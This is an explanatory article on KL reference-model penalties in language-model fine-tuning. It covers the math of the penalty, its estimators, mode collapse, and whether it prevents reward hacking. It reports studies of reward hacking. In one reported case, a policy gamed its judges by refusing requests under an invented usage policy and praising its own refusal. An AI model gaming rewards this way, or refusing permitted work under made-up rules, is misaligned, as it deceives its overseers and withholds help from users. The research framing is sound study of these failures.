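# Reference-model penalties in fine-tuning: what they preserve and what they block

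## What is a reference-model penalty, and what is it supposed to protect?

A reference-model penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of an earlier, frozen copy, called the reference model. The reference model is usually the model from the start of the training stage. Developers use the penalty during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant or a solver of math problems. They hope that the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, will learn the new task and keep its other abilities. But the penalty depends only on how far the two probability distributions differ, so it discourages wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

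### Kinds of fine-tuning

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Fine-tuning changes this distribution, and any change relative to the reference model, wanted or not, counts as drift.

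The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate given responses token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People choose between responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard recipe (SFT, then the reward model, then reinforcement learning) to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from 2024, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and makes each one more or less likely according to how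 far its reward is above or below the group's average.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and its loss directly includes the reference model. RLHF and RLVR learn from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model, while SFT and DPO usually learn from responses collected beforehand.

### The objective

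In reinforcement learning the penalized objective is expected reward minus β times a divergence:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[R_\theta(x)-\beta\,K_\theta(x)\big],\qquad R_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)],\qquad K_\theta(x)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here x is a prompt from the training set D, y is a response that the policy π_θ writes to it, and θ stands for the policy's weights. R_θ(x) is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and K_θ(x) is the divergence of its responses to that prompt from the reference model's. The reward r(x, y) comes from the reward model or the checking program, 𝔼 denotes an average, and π_ref is the reference model. The penalty strength β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence. At β = 0 the objective is the reward alone, and at a very large β the policy stays very close to the reference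 model. For any β in between, the optimal policy has a closed form, which is the reference distribution reweighted toward high-reward responses.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order because the average is taken over P's outputs. The reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), averages over the policy's outputs and grows large when the policy often writes things that the reference model almost never would. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), averages over the reference model's outputs and grows large when the policy has stopped writing things that the reference model writes often.

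The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence can change the penalty substantially. If the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and answer B 1%, and training moves the policy to an even split, the reverse KL is about 1.61 nats and the forward KL about 0.64. If the reference model is instead evenly split and training reduces B to 1%, the reverse KL is about 0.64 nats and the forward KL about 1.61. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in reinforcement learning, therefore penalizes making a rare answer common more than it penalizes abandoning a common one.

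### Computing the penalty

No one can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The policy writes a response. Both models then score the same tokens, and the code subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each token. Added up over the response, these differences estimate the reverse KL. In the older arrangement each difference, multiplied by β, comes off the reward at that token:

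$$r_t = r_\varphi(x, y_{\le t})-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The subscript t numbers the tokens, and r_φ is the reward model's score, which is usually given only at the last token. If the policy assigns a token probability 0.5 where the reference model assigned it 0.05, the log-ratio is about 2.3 nats. At β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty lowers the reward for that token by about 0.09.

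GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the loss and uses a different estimator, ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference model's probability of the token divided by the policy's. This estimator is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) showed that these choices change what the optimizer does. Both estimators give the right divergence on average, but their gradients differ. The plain log-ratio gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward. In the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty exerts no systematic pull at any β. GRPO's version has a biased gradient, though it trained stably in the paper's experiments, and a line of algebra on the paper's expression shows that at each token it pulls as the forward KL would. Two experiments can therefore report the same β but apply different penalties, which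 matters when interpreting a penalty that appears to have done nothing.

### Where it came from

The idea predates large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) wanted to use hand-written rewards, such as the rules of music theory, to improve recurrent neural networks that had already learned to generate melodies or molecules written as text. Earlier work had used the pretrained network only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote it. Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of the network and penalized the KL divergence from it, partly because they did not fully trust hand-written rewards. They borrowed the method from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy.

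Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human choices. They noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments, therefore, they fixed a target divergence and let β adapt:

$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t),\qquad e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

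In this formula, t counts updates rather than tokens. β rises when the policy has drifted past the target and falls when it has drifted less, changing by at most 2% per update. The target was 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) then applied the penalty to summaries of Reddit posts, with the SFT model as the reference. Using a reward model with a KL penalty against the SFT model became the usual arrangement in RLHF.

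Later recipes loosened the penalty. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty no longer counts drift from earlier rounds. Adaptive control of β has largely disappeared. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes, no penalty at all, and names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without one. Developers of such models still limit how far the policy moves from the recent version that generated the training samples, but this only slows each step and doesn't limit total drift from the starting point.

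### Four jobs for one term

Researchers have given this one term at least four jobs, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

The first purpose was to keep text coherent. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic, so they regarded the penalty as part of the definition of those tasks. They wrote that optimizing a sentiment score with no constraint would lead to incoherent text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains the mechanism by folding the penalty into the reward. The combined reward then includes a bonus for responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, which tend to be fluent, and another for responses to which the policy assigns low probability, which discourages it from always giving the same answer.

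A separate purpose of the penalty is to limit reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. Detecting it requires comparing the proxy reward, on which the model trains, with a more trusted gold reward, which serves only as a check. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, often close to what the reference model writes, and its scores are less reliable outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two purposes, keeping outputs close to that range and keeping them varied. Across a range of β values, they found that light optimization improved the summaries according to human judges, but under heavy optimization the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to human preference. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, which is one reason RLVR recipes can drop the penalty more easily.

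Jaques and colleagues aimed to preserve old capabilities, and Shah and colleagues still list forgetting among the problems the penalty is meant to mitigate. Forgetting is a loss of performance on tasks that the training stage did not target. The penalty is less directly connected to forgetting than to the other problems, because it normally applies to responses to training prompts, while forgetting shows up on other prompts.

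The fourth job, stabilizing optimization, concerns the training run more than the finished model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the bias in GRPO's estimator and reports that the correction helped training converge stably. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can steady asynchronous training, where the responses come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. The added stability may not justify a loss of reward. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers settled on β = 0.

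### Protecting or merely resisting

Whether the penalty does these jobs can partly be measured. For a model learning a task with checkable answers, the target gain is the rise in accuracy on that task, and the non-target drop is the average fall in accuracy on other tasks. For RLHF, the target gain is the rise in gold reward, and the damage is the proxy–gold gap, the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the gold reward.

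A penalty protects the model if, for the same gain on the target task, it reduces how much performance drops on non-target tasks or narrows the gap between proxy and gold scores. If it reduces the gain and the damage together, as stopping training earlier would, it is only resisting change.

Suppose a model gains 20 points on the target task and loses 8 elsewhere when trained without a penalty, but gains 12 and loses 4 when trained with one. To judge the penalty, we should compare the penalized run with the unpenalized run at the point where it had also gained 12 points. If the unpenalized run had lost 4 points by then, stopping it early would have worked as well as the penalty. If it had lost 6, the penalty protected 2 points of old capability. If it had lost only 3, the penalty increased forgetting by 1 point. The final scores can't distinguish these cases, so a fair test needs checkpoints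 along the unpenalized run, or a sweep of settings that traces the whole trade-off.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) present the clearest early challenge to the idea that the penalty protects against overoptimization. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. The large model's score served as the gold score and a small model's as the proxy. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, an effect they compared to early stopping. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

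Gao and colleagues give good reasons not to compare runs at equal KL divergence when the methods differ. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score) for a similar amount of optimization. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

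Ranking methods by how much they forget can give the reverse order once they are matched on how much they learned. In *PRISM*, Lin and Sun (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about common misconceptions and measured forgetting as the average change in prediction loss on five other benchmarks. Training only the top layers gave the lowest forgetting, 0.404, compared with 0.680 for their own method, which penalizes distortion of the model's internal features. But the partly frozen model had also learned the task less well, with a target loss of 0.924 against 0.872, and they concluded that it was at a different point on the trade-off. That seems right but incomplete. The remaining methods had target losses as high as 0.950 and forgetting of at least 0.75, so at least one of them learned less than the partly frozen model and still forgot far more. A single pair of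 numbers per method is often not enough to tell whether one method is better than another or just at a different point on the trade-off.

*Layers Matter* (2026) reverses the test by comparing how much new-task accuracy two penalties on the weights lose at the same amount of forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares whole curves of new-task accuracy against forgetting, and finds that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT at similar new-task performance.

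The same reasoning applies to other unwanted changes, such as subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait that those outputs do not visibly express. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the strength of a KL penalty and compared the model's accuracy on school mathematics with how strongly it picked up a preference for a particular animal. As the penalty weakened, accuracy recovered and began to level off before the preference did, so a moderate penalty kept most of the learning and blocked much of the trait. A penalty applied early and then relaxed did better than a constant one, and a penalty applied late did worse. If the penalty only slowed learning, its timing should not matter so much, so it seems to provide some real protection.

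*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports results less favorable to the penalty. Without a penalty, 29.6% of the model's responses were misaligned, and task accuracy was 99.9%. A strong KL penalty cut the misaligned share to 9.9%, but accuracy fell to 91.1%. A constraint only on drift along a direction tied to the trait cut the share to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. The KL penalty was clearly less selective, and only a comparison with an unpenalized run stopped at 91% accuracy could show whether it protected anything.

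*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse-KL penalty to SFT of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial and science questions. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the target task without restoring the old capabilities. Stopping training early should have preserved at least some of those capabilities.

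## Which changes does the penalty make expensive, and which does it let through?

A reverse-KL penalty is large when the policy often does something the reference model rarely did, but very small when the policy stops doing something the reference model rarely did. Both facts follow from the closed form of the optimal policy, which maximizes reward minus penalty.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y. The objective is then

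$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and the probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the maximum. It adds a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

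Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can bring it in.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. They show that maximizing the penalized objective is the same as minimizing KL(π || π*), so training with the penalty pulls the policy toward one fixed target distribution. Lambert's lecture uses this identity to contrast reinforcement learning with SFT, whose loss is a forward KL from the training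 data. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which Korbak and colleagues point out is true even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

Z cancels when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this holds at every β, so weakening the penalty doesn't improve the odds of a correct but unusual solution against a common one with the same reward. When the rewards differ, a weak penalty allows a large change in the odds. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference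 of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

If the reference model was equally unlikely to produce a new proof technique and a new way of fooling the reward model, only the reward in the formula can distinguish them.

### A worked example

Suppose that the reference model gives a common correct answer probability 0.20, a rare correct answer 0.001, and wrong answers 0.799 in total. If fine-tuning moves all the probability onto a set of answers and keeps the odds within the set the same, the KL divergence from the reference model is −ln of the set's total reference probability. Moving everything to the common answer therefore gives a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and moving everything to the rare one gives ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.28, while the reward for a correct answer might be 1.

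The policy could also keep both correct answers at their old relative odds. The penalty is then 1.604 nats, compared with 1.609 if it keeps only the common answer. At β = 0.04, this difference of 0.005 nats is worth 0.0002 of reward. The penalty therefore favors keeping the rare answer, but so slightly that almost any other influence on training could outweigh it.

If both correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the optimum at β = 0.1 gives the common answer a probability of 99.5% and the rare one 0.5%. Lowering β further barely changes these figures, because the rare answer makes up 0.5% of the reference model's correct answers.

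Now suppose that the common answer earns only 0.5, perhaps because it is incomplete, while the rare one still earns 1:

| β | Common answer (reward 0.5) | Rare answer (reward 1) | Wrong answers (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.2% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | under 0.001% |

The probability of the better answer rises from 4% to 99% as β falls by a factor of four. The two answers are equally likely when the reward difference equals β times the difference in log reference probability, here at β = 0.5 / ln 200, or about 0.094. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this rule in a small simulation with two high-reward regions, worth 0.75 and 1.0. The rule predicted that the preference would flip at β ≈ 0.132, and it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

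The penalty depends on the total probability of each kind of response, even though any single long response has a tiny probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical study of how RLVR narrows a model's range of strategies, uses an identity that shows this. If training changes how often the policy uses each strategy but not how it writes within a strategy, the KL divergence over whole responses equals the KL divergence over strategies. We can therefore read "common answer" and "rare answer" in the example as whole ways of solving a problem.

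### Reverse and forward KL as penalties

Suppose the reference model shows some behavior 1% of the time and the policy drops it completely. The reverse KL penalty is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, while the forward KL penalty is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models with rewards, explains the difference. A dropped item contributes zero to the reverse KL, whatever its old probability. Its contribution to the forward KL is its old probability times the log of the ratio of old to new probability, which grows without limit as the new probability approaches zero.

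By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL in either direction limits how far any single probability can have moved, so *TMPO* is wrong to present this limit as a guarantee that forward KL offers and reverse KL cannot. The limit is also too loose to protect most rare behavior. For it to guarantee that a 1% behavior survives at all, the divergence would have to be below 0.0002 nats.

Under the usual reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents collapse, but the probability can be too small to matter. If the 1% behavior earns 0.5 less reward than everything else, then at β = 0.05 it appears about once in two million responses.

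For a forward-KL penalty the optimum has a different form, which GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example where the rare answer has reward 1, the common one 0.5 and wrong answers 0, forward KL at β = 0.1 puts 88% on the rare answer, 4% on the common one and 8% on wrong answers. Reverse KL at the same β gave the rare answer only 42%, and wrong answers under 2%. So forward KL makes it easier for the policy to pick up rare behavior but harder to drop old behavior, including mistakes.

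The formula also implies that if rewards run from 0 to 1, every response keeps at least β/(1+β) of its reference probability, or about 9% at β = 0.1. As β falls, the probability of a low-reward response shrinks exponentially under reverse KL, but only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL.

Forward KL can still produce narrow outputs. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds under forward KL too, so a rare correct answer doesn't become more likely relative to a common one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* concludes that neither forward nor reverse KL prevents the collapse it studies, and that forward KL is vulnerable to excessive rewards. The worked example fits that conclusion, since the answer with the highest reward ended up with 88% of the probability and the other useful answer with 4%.

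Forward KL is also awkward to measure during reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy and not from the reference model.

### Loss of diversity

Researchers noticed the narrowing of outputs well before they agreed on its cause. GX-Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues on how RLHF affects generalization and diversity as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces variety. In RLVR, the usual evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that pass@1 often rises while pass@k falls.

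Li and colleagues see reverse KL as part of the problem and propose other divergences. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the problem more specifically. When a response is either right or wrong, the natural target is the reference distribution restricted to correct responses. A policy's reverse KL from that target is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a wrong response, so the standard objective can't use the target directly, and its optimal policy only approaches it as β goes to zero. If the model can't represent the target exactly, minimizing reverse KL favors concentrating on a few safe responses over covering all the correct ones. The paper cites experiments in which forward KL, or a mixture of forward and reverse KL, improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

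GX-Chen and colleagues disagree that the order of the KL matters most. They think the problem is the target itself, which in common settings has only one peak. They accept that when a target has many peaks, a model with few parameters, such as a single bell curve, will settle on one peak under reverse KL and spread over several under forward KL. But a flexible enough model can match such a target under either order, and they treat language models as flexible enough.

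This argument is convincing when rewards are unequal and β is small, because tiny differences in reward then determine which responses get most of the probability. It is weaker for RLVR, where all correct responses earn the same reward and the optimum therefore keeps the reference model's variety among them. The optimum also multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) on each training prompt, so it cannot lower pass@k on those prompts. If pass@k does fall on them, the policy hasn't reached the optimum. Part of the disagreement comes from GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of a multimodal distribution, which requires every high-reward response to have a high probability. The reference model may not meet that definition even before training.

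Their own experiment suggests that something besides the target affects the outcome. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred, but evidently at least one settled on 2. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's odds.

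*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and says that the KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure. The worked example shows how such pressure can arise. If both correct answers earn 1, a simple policy-gradient step raises each one's score in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so the common answer's score initially rises 200 times as much. Sampling adds noise, since with 64 responses per prompt, the rare answer appears in only about 6% of groups. The penalty pulls the odds back toward the reference, but only weakly when β is small. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of being common.

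GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every other good response the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

In the example at β = 0.1, the rare correct answer would receive an extra 0.53, just enough to make it as likely as the common one. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often without losing accuracy.

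On open-ended chat prompts the gains were less clear. A second reward model, not used in training, scored GRPO's responses at 1.32 and MARA's at 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the reverse-KL gain could be noise. Two of the three diversity measures improved, but diversity of meaning stayed below the starting model's. MARA also risks reinforcing rare bad responses that the reward model overrates, because it cancels the penalty for every response above the reward threshold and gives the rarest ones the largest bonus, whether or not they are good.

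### How the training code changes the penalty

So far the penalty has been an exact KL divergence, but training code uses an estimate. Besides the plain log-ratio, k₁, and GRPO's estimator, k₃, some code uses a squared version, k₂. With ρ again the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's, they are

$$k_1=-\log\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

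Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare the options by the number that ends up multiplying the gradient of a sampled response's log-probability. A positive number pushes the response's probability down, and a negative one pushes it up. They prove that k₂ in the loss has the same average gradient as k₁ in the reward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had already shown that k₂ has the correct gradient, although as an estimate of the divergence it is the biased one. The table gives the multipliers for responses that the policy has made more or less likely:

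| Policy probability ÷ reference probability | k₁ in the reward, or k₂ in the loss | k₃ in the loss (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/10 | −2.3 | −9 |
| 1/1000 | −6.9 | −999 |

With k₃ in the loss, the resistance to a newly common response never exceeds 1, however rare the response was before, while the pull toward an abandoned response becomes very large. This is the forward-KL pattern. Tang and Munos confirmed it in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where training with k₃ converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one. (They call this order "reverse", but it is KL(reference || policy).) If each answer in the worked example were a single token, the rare answer would therefore end up at 88% instead of 42% under GRPO's penalty at β = 0.1.

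k₃ protects abandoned behavior less reliably than the table suggests. Suppose the reference model shows a behavior 1% of the time and the policy has cut it to 0.001%. On average, k₃ pulls the behavior back more than a hundred times as strongly as the true reverse-KL gradient would. But that average comes from one sample in 100,000 with a multiplier of −999. A run that samples a prompt a few thousand times will probably never include such a sample, and if it does, the result could be the kind of explosive update that Liu and colleagues warn about.

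Where the estimator is placed matters as much as which estimator is used. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model with k₁ in the loss, where its gradient averages to zero. The run was almost the same as one with no penalty, even at β = 0.5, more than ten times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. Shah and colleagues found that the noise this gradient adds could make training unstable.

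They also found that using k₃ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. This happens because k₃ is never negative, so subtracting it from the reward also penalizes responses that the policy has already made too rare. That makes them rarer still and pushes the policy away from the reference model.

The two stable options are k₁ in the reward and k₃ in the loss, and evidence is mixed on how much the choice between them matters. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems at β = 0.001 and got similar curves of reward against KL divergence with both kinds of gradient. They suggest that forward and reverse KL are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference. When they instead trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started far apart, and the k₃ loss reduced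 the reverse KL only slightly.

Shah and colleagues found larger differences. At β = 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on math with k₁ in the reward scored 6% higher on math tests, in relative terms, than one trained with k₃ in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was larger on math (16%) than on the science subjects (4%). The Qwen result may mean that the correct gradient preserves old abilities better, but a difference in penalty strength could also explain part of the gap. The same β does not give the two estimators the same strength, and Shah and colleagues found that a larger β lowered performance with either.

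Tang and Munos show that a penalty computed separately at each token in the loss ignores that token's effect on later tokens, even when the gradient at each token is correct. An ordinary early token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would rarely generate, and the penalty on that token is then too weak. In their imitation experiment, gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

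Many training systems also reuse responses from a slightly older copy of the policy. The code should then weight each response by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the older copy was. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this weighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights each version of the penalty needs.

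## Does the penalty stop a model from gaming its reward?

A penalty with a fixed reference model usually delays reward hacking rather than preventing it. In most experiments, its effect is hard to distinguish from stopping training earlier, though some 2026 runs suggest it can do more.

### The early-stopping result

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. To train the proxies, they used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.

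Without a penalty, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that the gold score in reinforcement learning follows

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants (b has nothing to do with the penalty strength β). The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constant a was nearly the same for every proxy size, so b accounts for the differences between them. Larger proxies have a smaller b and tolerate more optimization before the gold score turns down. A larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

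They then varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. In these runs, the penalty acted like early stopping and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The gap may have widened because the closed-form optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. The penalty therefore discourages drift that doesn't raise proxy reward, but the extra proxy reward in these runs came with no measurable gain in gold reward.

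Stopping early still helps somewhat, and because a penalized run levels off, exactly when it stops matters less. But to choose β well, a developer needs to know roughly where the gold score peaks, which they would also need to know to stop an unpenalized run at the right time.

### Has the result held up?

The results of two later experiments seem to conflict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used scores from a language-model judge as rewards. They tried four penalty strengths and no penalty, and found similar reward hacking every time. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that a tenfold increase in β lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a separate judge preferred the policy's response to the SFT model's.

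| | Liu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Judge's score, from 0 to 9 | Reward-model score with no upper limit |
| Policy | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| Algorithm | GRPO, penalty in the loss | PPO, penalty in the reward |
| β | 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Length of training | Up to 1,200 steps | Two passes over about 33,000 examples |
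| Check on the reward | Scores from gpt-oss-120b | Win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 |
| Effect of a stronger penalty | Similar hacking | Lower proxy reward, higher win rate |

The early-stopping account predicts the result from Fu and colleagues, who compared runs at the same point in training rather than at the same KL divergence. If the weakly penalized run has already passed its gold peak, a run that has moved less far from the reference model will have a lower proxy score and a higher gold score. Fu and colleagues' ordinary PPO run, at β = 0.005, had certainly passed its peak. After one pass over the data, it won only 0.4% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

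The judge experiment is consistent with the same explanation if none of its penalties was strong enough to keep the policy from reaching the peak. We can't tell whether this was the case from β alone. At the optimum, the penalty is no larger than the policy's gain in reward, so the KL divergence is at most that gain divided by β. A gain of 5 points at β = 0.1 allows up to 50 nats, far more than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

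GRPO can weaken the penalty further. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so a penalty coefficient of β on the scaled reward is equivalent to β times that standard deviation on the original scale. When nearly every response scores close to 9, the standard deviation is small, which makes the effective penalty small too. If the runs used GRPO's usual estimator, the penalty's push against a token that training had made more common could never exceed β, which was at most 0.1 in these runs, while the scaled rewards are typically around 1.

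A possible error in Liu and colleagues' paper complicates this reading. They write that policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01, but a stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach, so they may have meant smaller. In that case, the stronger penalties limited the training judge's scores but the gold scores still indicated hacking, which would be a worse result than early stopping.

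Policies can also game the gold score. In the same study's main experiments, which used no KL penalty, some policies trained with judges that reason before scoring also earned high marks from the gold judge. One did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that praised the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them followed this pattern. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark with a different judge, the policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The gap between proxy and gold scores can therefore be small because both judges overrate the same responses, so a penalty that narrows the gap doesn't necessarily improve the responses.

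Fu and colleagues got their best results by changing the reward. Capping it had much the same effect as a larger β. Their own method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a reference response's score from the reward and passes the difference through a sigmoid, which levels off at 0 and 1. With β still at 0.005, the model trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 70.8% on AlpacaEval. They acknowledge that the method does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so with this method too, it matters less exactly when training stops.

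### A checker with known mistakes

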